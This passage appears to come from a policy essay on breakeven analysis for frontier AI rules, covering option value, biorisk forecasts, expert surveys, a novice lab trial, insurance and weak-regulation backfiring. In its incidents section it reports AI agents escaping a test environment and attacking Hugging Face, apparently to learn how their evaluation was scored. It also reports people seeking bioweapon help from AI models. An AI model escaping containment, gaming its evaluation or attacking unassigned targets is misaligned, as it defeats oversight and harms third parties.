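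The range narrows if the danger may arrive before the reports. If waiting means the strict rule prevents only a 1.6% chance of the loss instead of 2%, reports are the best choice between about 9% and 44%.

A first step creates an option only under certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies how companies adopt AI, takes three from earlier research: a credible right to act later, a limited loss if things go badly, and a meaningful decision still to come. A reporting rule fails the first condition if officials have no power to act on what they learn. It may fail the second if a leak of the reports could help a thief steal a model, because the possible loss would then be much larger than the $100 million spent on compliance. It fails the third if Congress would make the same decision on the strict rule whatever the reports showed.

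### When waiting is worth more

Option value can also favor delaying a rule. A rule can be hard to undo once companies have paid to comply and an office exists to enforce it. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, but repealing a statute takes a majority in a legislature. Compliance may also become cheaper, which is another reason to wait.

Suppose companies would have to spend $200 million on new systems to comply with a rule today, but only $40 million if they waited two years. The rule also costs $50 million a year to run. Starting now instead of in two years would cost an additional $260 million, with $160 million going to systems and $100 million to running costs. To justify the early start, the rule would have to lower the probability of a $100 billion loss by 0.26 percentage points over the two years.

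We now also assume a 50% chance that later research shows the rule to be useless. If the legislature then fails to repeal it and companies keep paying $10 million a year for ten years, the expected waste is $50 million. Waiting for the research would avoid this waste, so the early start has to achieve 0.31 percentage points to break even. A legislature can reduce the waste by giving the rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless lawmakers renew it.

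In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock try to combine the benefits of acting early and waiting. They recommend that governments avoid strict rules for now but build the capacity to regulate later, through reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, testing programs and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. This capacity takes a long time to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious may be too late.

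Winter and Bullock expect their measures to place only negligible burdens on companies. Whistleblower protections should cost companies very little, but mandatory testing, which Winter and Bullock include among the capacities to build, could delay releases. They also argue that when the stakes are this high, almost anything that even slightly improves the odds is worth the burden. But, as with Jones's estimate, high stakes aren't evidence that a particular measure improves the odds.

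### Rules that start when compliance gets cheap

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes a way to commit to a rule now and postpone its cost. Its two authors, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, such as running evaluations, watching for security incidents and filing reports. A legislature could therefore pass a law with what they call an **automatability trigger**, a clause that delays the law's effect until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply.

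Their example is a law that would fine anyone who exports certain model weights without authorization. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and could substantially help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could tell whether a model was covered. The system would have to:

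- wrongly flag no more than 1% of the models that the law doesn't cover
- miss no more than 1% of those it does cover
- be available to every regulated company on fair terms for at most $10,000 per evaluation
- produce a summary that a person can easily review.

A trigger limits the cost for every company, while a threshold based on computing power is only meant to ensure that the companies that pay are rich. Software developers can also see from a trigger that a market for compliance tools is coming.

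The 1% limits are less strict than they sound. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, a system that just meets them would flag about ten harmless models for each dangerous one, so the human review would matter a lot. The second limit is also hard to verify, because the Secretary would need many models known to be dangerous to measure how often the system misses one.

Automation can't reduce every cost. An AI agent can't guard a data center, and some testing needs people. If a law requires a company to wait six months before publishing a model's weights, better software won't shorten the wait. Delay often costs far more than paperwork, so a trigger may do the least to limit the largest cost.

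The paper acknowledges that a trigger may also start a rule too late, if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap. Breakeven analysis shows that this can happen because a trigger based only on cost ignores the benefit. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and lowers the annual probability of a $100 billion loss by 0.02 percentage points, which is worth $20 million. A legislature could reasonably set the trigger to start the rule once its annual cost falls to $20 million. If more dangerous models then raised the benefit to $80 million while the cost stayed at $50 million, the trigger would still keep the rule from starting, and the country would lose $30 million a year in expected net benefits. A second trigger could prevent this by starting the rule when models reach a specified level of danger, regardless of the cost of compliance.

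### Economic models of learning about harm

Whether to restrict AI while learning about it depends partly on how the learning happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that learning comes with time. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses when to switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and every year without one makes society more confident that it won't. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back.

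A sector should adopt the new technology when:

gain this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × long-run loss

In the numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so the chance of one in the first year is about 1%. The estimated chance that a disaster will ever happen falls slowly, to 13% after ten years without one and about 8% after 20. Half of the sectors that have adopted the technology would be unable to stop using it.

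If the economy grows at 2% a year under the old technology and would grow at 2.6% under the new one, the best path takes about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere. At 3.8%, it takes almost 60 years. Faster growth makes slower adoption better because the damage from a disaster grows along with the technology, while a short delay gives up only a small part of a very large future gain. Companies would adopt the technology sooner, since they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes or a regulatory sandbox. The sandbox would let low-risk sectors adopt freely and hold back the most dangerous ones until society had learned more.

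*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a different assumption about learning. In its two-period model, society discovers harm by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If society can stop using AI that turns out to be harmful, wide early use becomes more attractive because it reveals the problem sooner.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 3. A benefit in the second period is worth 0.9 today. With a 40% chance of harm, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2. But there is a 60% chance that no harm appears and society gains 0.9 from the second period, which adds 0.54 and makes early use worthwhile overall. Without the learning, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 33%. With it, the limit rises to 49%. (Gans's draft prints the formula for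 this limit with a minus sign where his own equation for the payoff gives a plus, and would put it at 90%.)

The table gives his general results for how learning changes adoption in the first period. Before learning anything, an optimist expects AI to be, on balance, beneficial and a pessimist expects it to be harmful.

| How society learns about harm | If it can stop using AI | If it can't stop |
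|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; some pessimists try it |
| By testing in a laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

With the same numbers, an optimist who puts the chance of harm at 30% and can't reverse adoption should start at about 59% of full use instead of 100%. A pessimist who puts it at 35% should start at about 46% instead of zero.

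Gans's case for speed fits ordinary harms better than catastrophes. He has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which can appear at a tolerable scale and give governments time to respond. With a catastrophe, the first clear sign of harm could be the catastrophe itself. Laboratory tests can reveal some dangers beforehand, such as help with biological weapons, but the flaw that led to Fable 5's suspension became known only after the model's release.

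Because nobody can recall published weights, delay has much more option value for models released that way.

When a regulator has no information about how companies learn about harm, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) recommends limiting how much a company can scale up a technology in a given period and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. The paper proves that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whether learning comes from use or from time. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, reaches a similar conclusion about limits that resemble sandboxes. However, a policy that is best in the worst case can still be too cautious in more likely cases.

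None of these models gives a dollar value for an audit or a reporting rule. An agency that cites one of them to support a delay should state whether it expects to learn by testing or by use, and whether it could reverse a release, because changing those two assumptions can make the model favor speed instead.

### Adding these benefits to a breakeven analysis

An agency should first calculate the required risk reduction without counting public trust or option value. If the rule plausibly achieves that reduction, the agency doesn't need to count them. If the rule falls short, the agency should state the gap in dollars and calculate how large each benefit would have to be to close it.

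Take a rule that costs $50 million a year and has $5 million in measured benefits. Suppose the agency finds it plausible that the rule lowers the annual probability of a $100 billion loss by 0.03 percentage points, which is worth $30 million. The gap is $15 million a year. Any one of the following would fill it:

- Americans value the peace of mind at 4.4 cents each a year, apart from any increase in safety.
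- Chatbot use rises by 0.008%, with new users gaining as much as existing ones.
- Each year, there is a 3% chance that information from the rule stops the government from adopting a useless $500 million rule.

The agency can then give its evidence for each one. The polls don't measure the dollar value of the peace of mind, and no survey could detect a 0.008% rise in use. For the option value, the agency could name the decision that the information might change and say who would make it and when. If it can't name one, it should count the option value as zero. It should also list effects in the other direction, such as users who leave because of new restrictions, or a rule that stays in force after it stops being useful.

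If the rule breaks even only when gains in public trust are counted, the agency should present it as a measure to increase trust and compare it with cheaper alternatives, such as a voluntary label. It should also state how many millions of dollars those gains must be worth for the benefits to justify the costs, rather than writing only that they do so "in light of public confidence."

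## Evidence on whether a required risk reduction is plausible

To judge whether a rule can achieve its required risk reduction, an agency needs evidence about the baseline probability, the size of the loss and the rule's effectiveness. Forecasts and surveys mainly provide evidence about the baseline probability. Experiments can show how much AI adds to a particular danger, and incident records show how often smaller incidents occur.

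### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

A study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) comes closest to what an agency would need, because the participants gave annual probabilities both with and without safeguards. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. The table gives the median expert's answers, taken from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study.

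| Scenario | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the safeguards lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, or by 0.85 percentage points. The 1.5% in the abstract belongs to a different scenario from the 0.4%, so the 1.1-point difference between them does not measure the effect of the safeguards.

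At $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths would be a loss of $1 trillion, so a risk reduction of 0.85 percentage points is worth $8.5 billion a year. A rule costing $50 million a year would break even if it achieved about 0.6% of that reduction.

This result depends on counting deaths worldwide. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If they suffered 4% of the deaths, the US loss would be $40 billion and the safeguards would be worth $340 million a year to the United States. The same rule would then have to achieve about 15% of the reduction.

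The safeguards in the question also go well beyond a reporting or audit rule. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies would have to require DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders. Screening is not an AI rule, so an agency can't credit an AI rule with the whole 0.85-point reduction. If screening alone would lower the risk to 0.6%, the AI safeguards would lower it by only another 0.2 points, a reduction worth $2 billion a year worldwide.

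Individual forecasts also vary widely around the medians. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters and experts about a similar outbreak that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower and another quarter were 1% or higher. The table shows how effective a $50 million rule would need to be at each of these figures.

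| Annual chance of the outbreak | Counting deaths worldwide | Counting US deaths only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (lower quartile) | 100% | cannot break even |
| 0.3% (median) | 1.7% | 42% |
| 1% (upper quartile) | 0.5% | 12.5% |

Even these percentages are too low for an AI rule, because the forecasts include laboratory accidents and attacks that have nothing to do with AI. If AI accounted for half of the risk, the rule would have to remove twice as large a share of that half.

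An agency that trusts all the forecasters equally should use the mean of their probabilities rather than the median, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. The mean of the three figures in the table is 0.435%. However, one extreme answer can dominate a mean. In a group of 77 forecasts, a single answer of 30% would add 0.39 percentage points to the mean, which is more than the median forecast.

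People may also revise their forecasts less than they said they would. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could match the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test, which most participants in the first study had not expected until after 2030. The median expert in that study had put the risk at 1.5% if this happened, but the median in the later survey was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys questioned different mixes of people, but it is a reason to be careful with the 0.85 points, which come from the same kind of hypothetical question.

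### Surveys about extreme outcomes

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its fourth survey came out in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the change in opinion. The mean rose only from 16.2% in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can double the median. AI Impacts collected the later answers in December 2024, so they are older than the publication date suggests.

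About 10% of the invited researchers responded, and AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 responses. It sampled people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. This sample probably underrepresents frontier developers' staff, because those companies now publish less. The choice of respondents can greatly change the answer. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to nearly the same question was between 40% and 60%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

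An agency would need a time period to use the 10% in a breakeven analysis, and the question didn't give one. If the risk is spread evenly, 10% is about 0.53% a year over 20 years or 0.14% a year over 75 years. With a $13 trillion loss, which far understates the loss from extinction, a $50 million rule would need to remove about 0.07% of the risk to break even for the 20-year period, or 0.27% for the 75-year period. Both reductions are so small that the choice of period hardly matters.

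*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the same question. Their agreement with the human median is not independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing, some of which discusses earlier surveys.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the risks if organizations and governments added no new precautions. With "pragmatic mitigations," it stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

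The highest-rated risk, dangerous capabilities, had a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe without new precautions, or about 4.7% a year. With the mitigations, the chance was still above 10%, or about 2.1% a year. The mitigations would lower the annual probability by at most 2.6 percentage points. If a catastrophe caused a $100 billion loss, that reduction would be worth at most $2.6 billion a year. A rule that costs $50 million a year would have to achieve at least 2% of the reduction to break even.

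An agency could easily misuse these figures. Valued at $10 million a life, a million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold, so the experts may have had losses of very different sizes in mind. The 24 categories also overlap. If they were separate and independent, a 5% chance of each would mean a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues caution that their numbers summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They also cite a much lower estimate from an earlier forecasting tournament, whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

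Other surveys ask what people want done, which is even harder to convert into a probability. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security experts (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*), and most put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing AI leadership (*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026). Comparing a risk with a limit resembles breakeven analysis, but an agency would still need to know how large a catastrophe the experts had in mind and how much a rule would reduce the risk.

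### A laboratory trial with novices

Experiments can replace some of these opinions with measurements. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work involved in building a virus. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants worked alone on five tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

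Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from a cut of about three quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

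Other results suggest a modest benefit. With AI, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without it, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pools results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35.

This multiplier could help set a baseline probability. Suppose that without AI there is a 0.1% chance each year that a novice causes a $1 trillion epidemic, and that AI raises this chance in proportion to success in the laboratory. If the multiplier is 1.32, AI adds 0.032 percentage points, an expected loss of $320 million a year, and a $50 million rule would have to remove about 16% of that loss to break even. If the multiplier is 2.35, the rule would have to remove only about 4% of the added loss. If it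 is 0.69, AI adds no risk for the rule to remove.

But these figures describe models from mid-2025. By late 2026, developers had released more capable ones, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and people had more practice at getting useful help from AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial was also easier than a real attack, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. They studied only novices, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same model because she would notice its mistakes.

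AI appears to help novices much more in tests on a computer than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. An agency that put 4.16 into the calculation above would get an added risk of 0.316 points, about ten times the estimate from the laboratory. But answering questions correctly doesn't show that a novice can keep cells alive, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

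The trial did change some forecasts. Before Parry and colleagues revealed the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Afterward, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If an outbreak caused a $1 trillion loss, that drop would lower the expected loss by $1 billion a year, far more than most of the rules considered so far would cost.

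Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what they would predict after seeing the results of a future trial. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded, their median forecast would be 0.7%. An agency could repeat the trial with each year's models and use such answers to update its baseline, although the forecasters might not revise their forecasts as they said they would.

Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers in their trial. A new trial could add a third group that uses the same models with the classifiers on. The difference between the two AI groups would show how much the safeguards reduce the help that novices get. The new trial would need many more participants, since only nine of the 153 in the original completed the core tasks.

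### Incidents and near misses

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* recounts the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had broken out of their test environment. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. NDTV also reports that Anthropic and Google have disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons.

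None of these events caused mass harm, but they show that two steps toward a catastrophe can happen in practice. Agents can attack a target that nobody told them to attack, and people do try to get help with biological weapons. Evidence of these attempts to get help adds to the laboratory trial, in which researchers measured how well people did but not how many would try. However, developers can count only the attempts they notice, and a careful attacker might use a downloaded model that no company monitors.

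The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. About four years have passed without one since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If the annual probability of a catastrophe were p, the chance of four years without one would be (1 − p)⁴. This is still about 5% when p is 53%, so the record alone rules out only annual probabilities above about 53%. If the danger is growing, the record is even weaker evidence about future risk.

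Near misses are more common, so an agency can learn more from them:

baseline probability = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Suppose there are three serious near misses a year. To break even, a $50 million rule aimed at preventing a $100 billion catastrophe must lower the annual probability of that catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. Even a perfect rule could do this only if at least 1 in 6,000 near misses would otherwise become a catastrophe. Incident records can show how many near misses occur, but they give only a loose upper limit on the chance that one becomes a catastrophe. After ten near misses and no catastrophe, that chance could still be as high as 26% by the same 5% standard.

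The number of reported incidents could rise even as the danger fell, because mandatory reporting would reveal incidents that developers previously kept to themselves. It could also rise because companies run more agents. An agency should therefore track a rate, such as incidents per million hours of agent use, and keep the definition of an incident the same from year to year.

Records of near misses can also help estimate a rule's effectiveness, because reviewers could judge whether the rule would have stopped each one. For example, a security standard for test environments might have stopped the Hugging Face attack, but a duty to test models before release would not. If reviewers decided that a rule would have stopped three incidents out of ten, its estimated effectiveness would be 30%, with a 95% range of about 7% to 65%. A $50 million rule aimed at a $100 billion loss would break even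 at a baseline risk of 0.75% a year at the low end of that range and 0.08% a year at the high end.

However, near misses may not resemble the catastrophe that matters most. A rule that would have stopped every escaped agent in 2026 might do nothing to prevent a biological attack. Reviewers who know how an incident happened may also be too confident that a rule would have prevented it.

### Risk models and insurance premiums

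*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a quantitative risk model that uses historical cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events to convert the results of AI tests into an annual risk. For example, it considers an AI system that raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza.

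A simplified version with made-up numbers shows which inputs matter. Suppose there are a million such students, so the system enables another 100,000 of them. If 1 in 10 million capable people attempts an attack each year and a tenth of attempts cause an epidemic, the added risk is:

100,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 10% = 0.1% a year

For a $1 trillion loss, a $50 million rule would have to remove 5% of this risk. If only 1 in 100 million capable people made an attempt, the rule would have to remove half of it. At 1 in a billion, the rule could not break even. The share of people who would attempt an attack therefore matters as much as anything an AI test measures, and the evidence for it comes from a few historical cases. Because the model is written out, someone who disputes that share can change it without redoing the rest.

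Insurance premiums could provide an estimate of the baseline risk from someone who loses money if the estimate is wrong. Suppose an insurer charges $20 million a year for a policy that pays $1 billion if a model causes a disaster, and half the premium covers expenses and profit. The other $10 million implies that the insurer estimates about a 1% annual chance of paying out. At that baseline, a rule costing $50 million a year cannot break even on billion-dollar losses, because even eliminating the risk would prevent only about $10 million a year in expected losses.

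The same premium would provide no information about a $100 billion loss, because the insurer would still pay only $1 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Even without the exclusion, a developer has little reason to buy cover for damages larger than it could pay, since bankruptcy already limits its losses. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against these risks, ideally through an insurer they jointly own. Premiums under such a mandate would be better evidence than ordinary market premiums for losses up to the coverage limit.

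Insurers' discounts could also provide evidence about effectiveness. If the insurer in the example charged $18 million to a developer that had passed an independent audit, and the insurer's expenses and profit stayed at $10 million, it would expect the audited developer's claims to be a fifth lower. Part of the difference might exist without the audit, because safer companies may be more willing to have one. The price could also be wrong. Trout cites critics' examples of insurers underpricing risk to win customers, and of safety requirements that became box-checking exercises. An insured developer may also take more risks because the insurer will pay for the damage.

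### The effect of a legal mandate

The effect of a legal mandate has the least evidence behind it of any input to the analysis. The forecasters in the biological study assumed that the safeguards were in place, and Saeri's experts assumed the same about their mitigations. A trial could show that a classifier works, but a law changes the risk only to the extent that developers use the classifier because of it:

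effect of the law = effect of the safeguard × rise in its use caused by the law

Use here means the share of the risk that comes from developers who have the safeguard. If full use would lower the annual risk of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points, as in the forecast, a $50 million law would have to raise use by about 0.6 points to break even if the agency counted deaths worldwide, and by 15 points if it counted only US deaths. A 15-point increase would be impossible if developers responsible for 90% of the risk already had the safeguard, because use could rise by only 10 points.

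Jones had to assume how effective safety spending would be, and the limited optimism of Romanosky's expert panel is only opinion. The state laws will not provide an easy natural experiment either. They take effect at different times, but developers offer the same models in every state, so there is no unregulated state for comparison. Comparing companies just above and below the $500 million revenue threshold would be more informative if there were more than a handful of them.

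A more realistic approach is to measure how developers' practices change. Illinois could record how many problems auditors find, how many of them the developer already knew about, and how quickly it fixes them. If auditors found 20 serious problems and the developer was already fixing 18, at most two of the fixes could be credited to the audit. Before the first audits begin, the state would need to record each developer's existing practices as a baseline.

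## Where breakeven analysis fails for AI rules

Every breakeven result for a frontier AI rule depends on at least one untested assumption. The table gives annual figures for the worked examples, assuming five large developers and ten new frontier models a year. The first cost is based on an official estimate of hours, and the cost of tests comes from a nonprofit's estimate. The other costs are illustrative.

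| Mandate | Annual cost | 1 billion dollar loss | 100 billion dollar loss | 13 trillion dollar loss | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the government, paperwork only | $750,000 | 0.075% | 1 in 133,000 | 1 in 17 million | Officials notice a danger and can stop it |
| The same, with government staff, leaks and false alarms | $33 million | 3.3% | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 390,000 | Leaks and false alarms are rare |
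| Safety plans and incident reports | $3 million | 0.3% | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 4.3 million | Without the law, some developers would have no plan or would drop it |
| Independent audits | $25 million | 2.5% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 520,000 | Much of the risk comes from developers breaking their own plans |
| Tests before release | $16 million | 1.6% | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 810,000 | Bad results change what developers release |
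| A 30-day delay to every release | $1.4 billion | cannot break even | 1.4% | 1 in 9,300 | Nobody uses an equally dangerous model in the meantime |
| Security for model weights | $100 million | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 130,000 | A thief could not soon get an equally good model another way |

The costs differ by a factor of almost 2,000. Two people who agree on every cost could still disagree about every rule because of the last column. Critics also have more general objections to the method.

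### A large enough loss can justify any cost

At a loss of $13 trillion, even the delay would have to lower the probability of disaster by only about 1 in 9,300 to break even. An analyst who wants a lower threshold can assume a worse disaster. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, and a rule costing $100 billion a year would break even if it lowered the annual probability of that loss by only 1 in 34,000. Few people would accept such an expensive rule on that basis.

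If an analysis shows the result for several loss sizes, readers can see when a rule looks worthwhile only at the largest. It also helps to state how effective the rule must be to break even, because the largest disasters are usually the least likely. If the baseline probability of the $13 trillion loss is 1 in 10,000 a year, even a delay that eliminated the risk wouldn't break even.

Comparing a rule with cheaper alternatives is a better check because the result depends less on the size of the loss. Suppose one rule costs $1 billion and removes 3% of a risk, while another costs $100 million and removes 2%. The first costs $333 million for each percent of the risk it removes and the second costs $50 million, whether the disaster would cost $1 billion or $3.4 quadrillion. The more expensive rule costs an extra $900 million and removes one additional percent. If other measures are available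 at $50 million per percent, that $900 million would remove 18%.

An enormous loss also magnifies mistakes about whether a rule helps at all. Suppose there is a 51% chance that a rule lowers the annual probability of catastrophe by 1 in a million and a 49% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 1 in 50 million. At a $13 trillion loss, that is worth $260,000 a year, compared with $13 million if the rule were certain to help.

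Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis to agencies that can't quantify a benefit. The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner have pressed agencies to quantify such benefits anyway, even roughly. For AI rules, an agency can partly combine these approaches by publishing the breakeven threshold with its own range for the rule's effectiveness. Critics can then challenge the range. An agency can make the threshold look easy to meet by choosing a worse disaster, but it is harder to skew the range that way.

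### Several rules can claim the same risk reduction

An agency that analyzes rules one at a time can approve several that could not break even together. To check for this, it can add up the required reductions in the probability of the loss and compare the total with the baseline probability. Without the delay and the wider costs of reporting, the five mandates in the table cost about $145 million a year. To break even against a $100 billion loss, they must lower its annual probability by a combined 0.145 percentage points. If the baseline is 0.12% a year, each mandate could in principle break even alone, but the five together could not, even if they eliminated the risk. With the delay and the wider costs, the total is about $1.58 billion a year, and the baseline would have to be at least 1.6% a year for the five to break even.

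A set of rules can pass this check even if one of them costs more than it is worth. Suppose the baseline is 1% and each of the five mandates removes 4% of whatever risk the others leave. Together they remove 18.5%, which is worth $185 million a year, and they cost $145 million, so the net benefit is about $40 million. But weight security costs $100 million and adds at most $40 million of benefit. The other four mandates are worth $151 million and cost $45 million, so dropping weight security raises the net benefit to $106 million.

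Rules can also make each other more effective, in which case adding up their separate effects understates the total. For example, safeguards that developers add after testing do little against a thief who can copy the model's weights and remove the safeguards, so a testing rule can prevent more harm when a security rule makes theft harder. An agency should therefore compare whole sets of rules, with and without each rule, instead of ranking the rules by their separate results.

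### A safety rule can make products less safe

The formula gives the reduction that a rule needs, but it can't reveal that the rule increases the risk. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show one way this can happen. Their model, which they later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, has two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how safe to make it. A second company adapts the model for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer still. They share the revenue, which in the simplest version depends only on the safety of the final product:

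developer's profit = developer's share × final safety − (safety the developer adds)²

second company's profit = its share × final safety − (safety it adds)²

Because of the squares, the first improvements are cheap and each further one costs more. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the final product has 0.5, and each earns a profit of 0.1875.

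Now a regulator requires the second company's product to have a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer can stop investing in safety, because its partner must supply the whole 0.49 to sell the product legally. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the partner's falls to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business. The final product is slightly less safe than without the rule.

If the two companies split the revenue equally, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by almost a quarter near the bottom of that range. A standard below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 raises safety as long as both companies stay in the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some weak standard lowers safety however the companies divide the revenue, unless one of them takes all of it. In a simulation that added the product's performance and three downstream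 companies, a standard that applied only to those three made two of their products less safe.

Duties on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies would not reach this result without the rule, because once the developer has paid for its share of the safety, the second company earns more by adding less than it promised. Both companies would pay something to have the rule because it makes that promise credible.

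Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure any existing law. It also assumes that the regulator can set a precise safety level and punish every violation, and it includes only one developer, so downstream companies can't switch to a rival that does more of the safety work. The state laws on safety plans put their duties on developers, so the result is mainly a warning about proposals to regulate uses of AI instead. It could also matter if a government combined light duties for developers with stricter ones for hospitals and banks, because a later abstract of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* says that weak rules can backfire when they fall "predominantly" on downstream companies.

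A rule that increases the risk it was meant to reduce has negative effectiveness in a breakeven analysis. If a rule costing $50 million a year raised the annual probability of a $100 billion loss by 0.01 percentage points, its total expected cost would be $60 million a year, and assuming a larger loss would increase that total. An agency therefore has to consider how companies that the rule does not cover will respond.

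### Development that moves abroad

Opponents of AI rules often predict that developers will leave. NetChoice, a technology trade group, claimed that California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, would push AI research and investment out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, so nobody could test the prediction. Writers at the Hoover Institution apply a similar argument to the whole country, saying that other nations will not pause while Washington debates. The Townhall column *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026) reports warnings by Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world.

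An agency can include this possibility in the calculation. Suppose a $50 million rule removes 10% of the risk from the development it covers, and that the baseline probability of a $100 billion loss is 1% a year. Suppose also that development abroad is 50% riskier. If a share *s* of development leaves because of the rule:

net effectiveness = 10% − (60% × s)

The rule needs a net effectiveness of 5% to break even, so no more than 8.3% of development can leave. If more than 16.7% leaves, the rule makes a catastrophe more likely.

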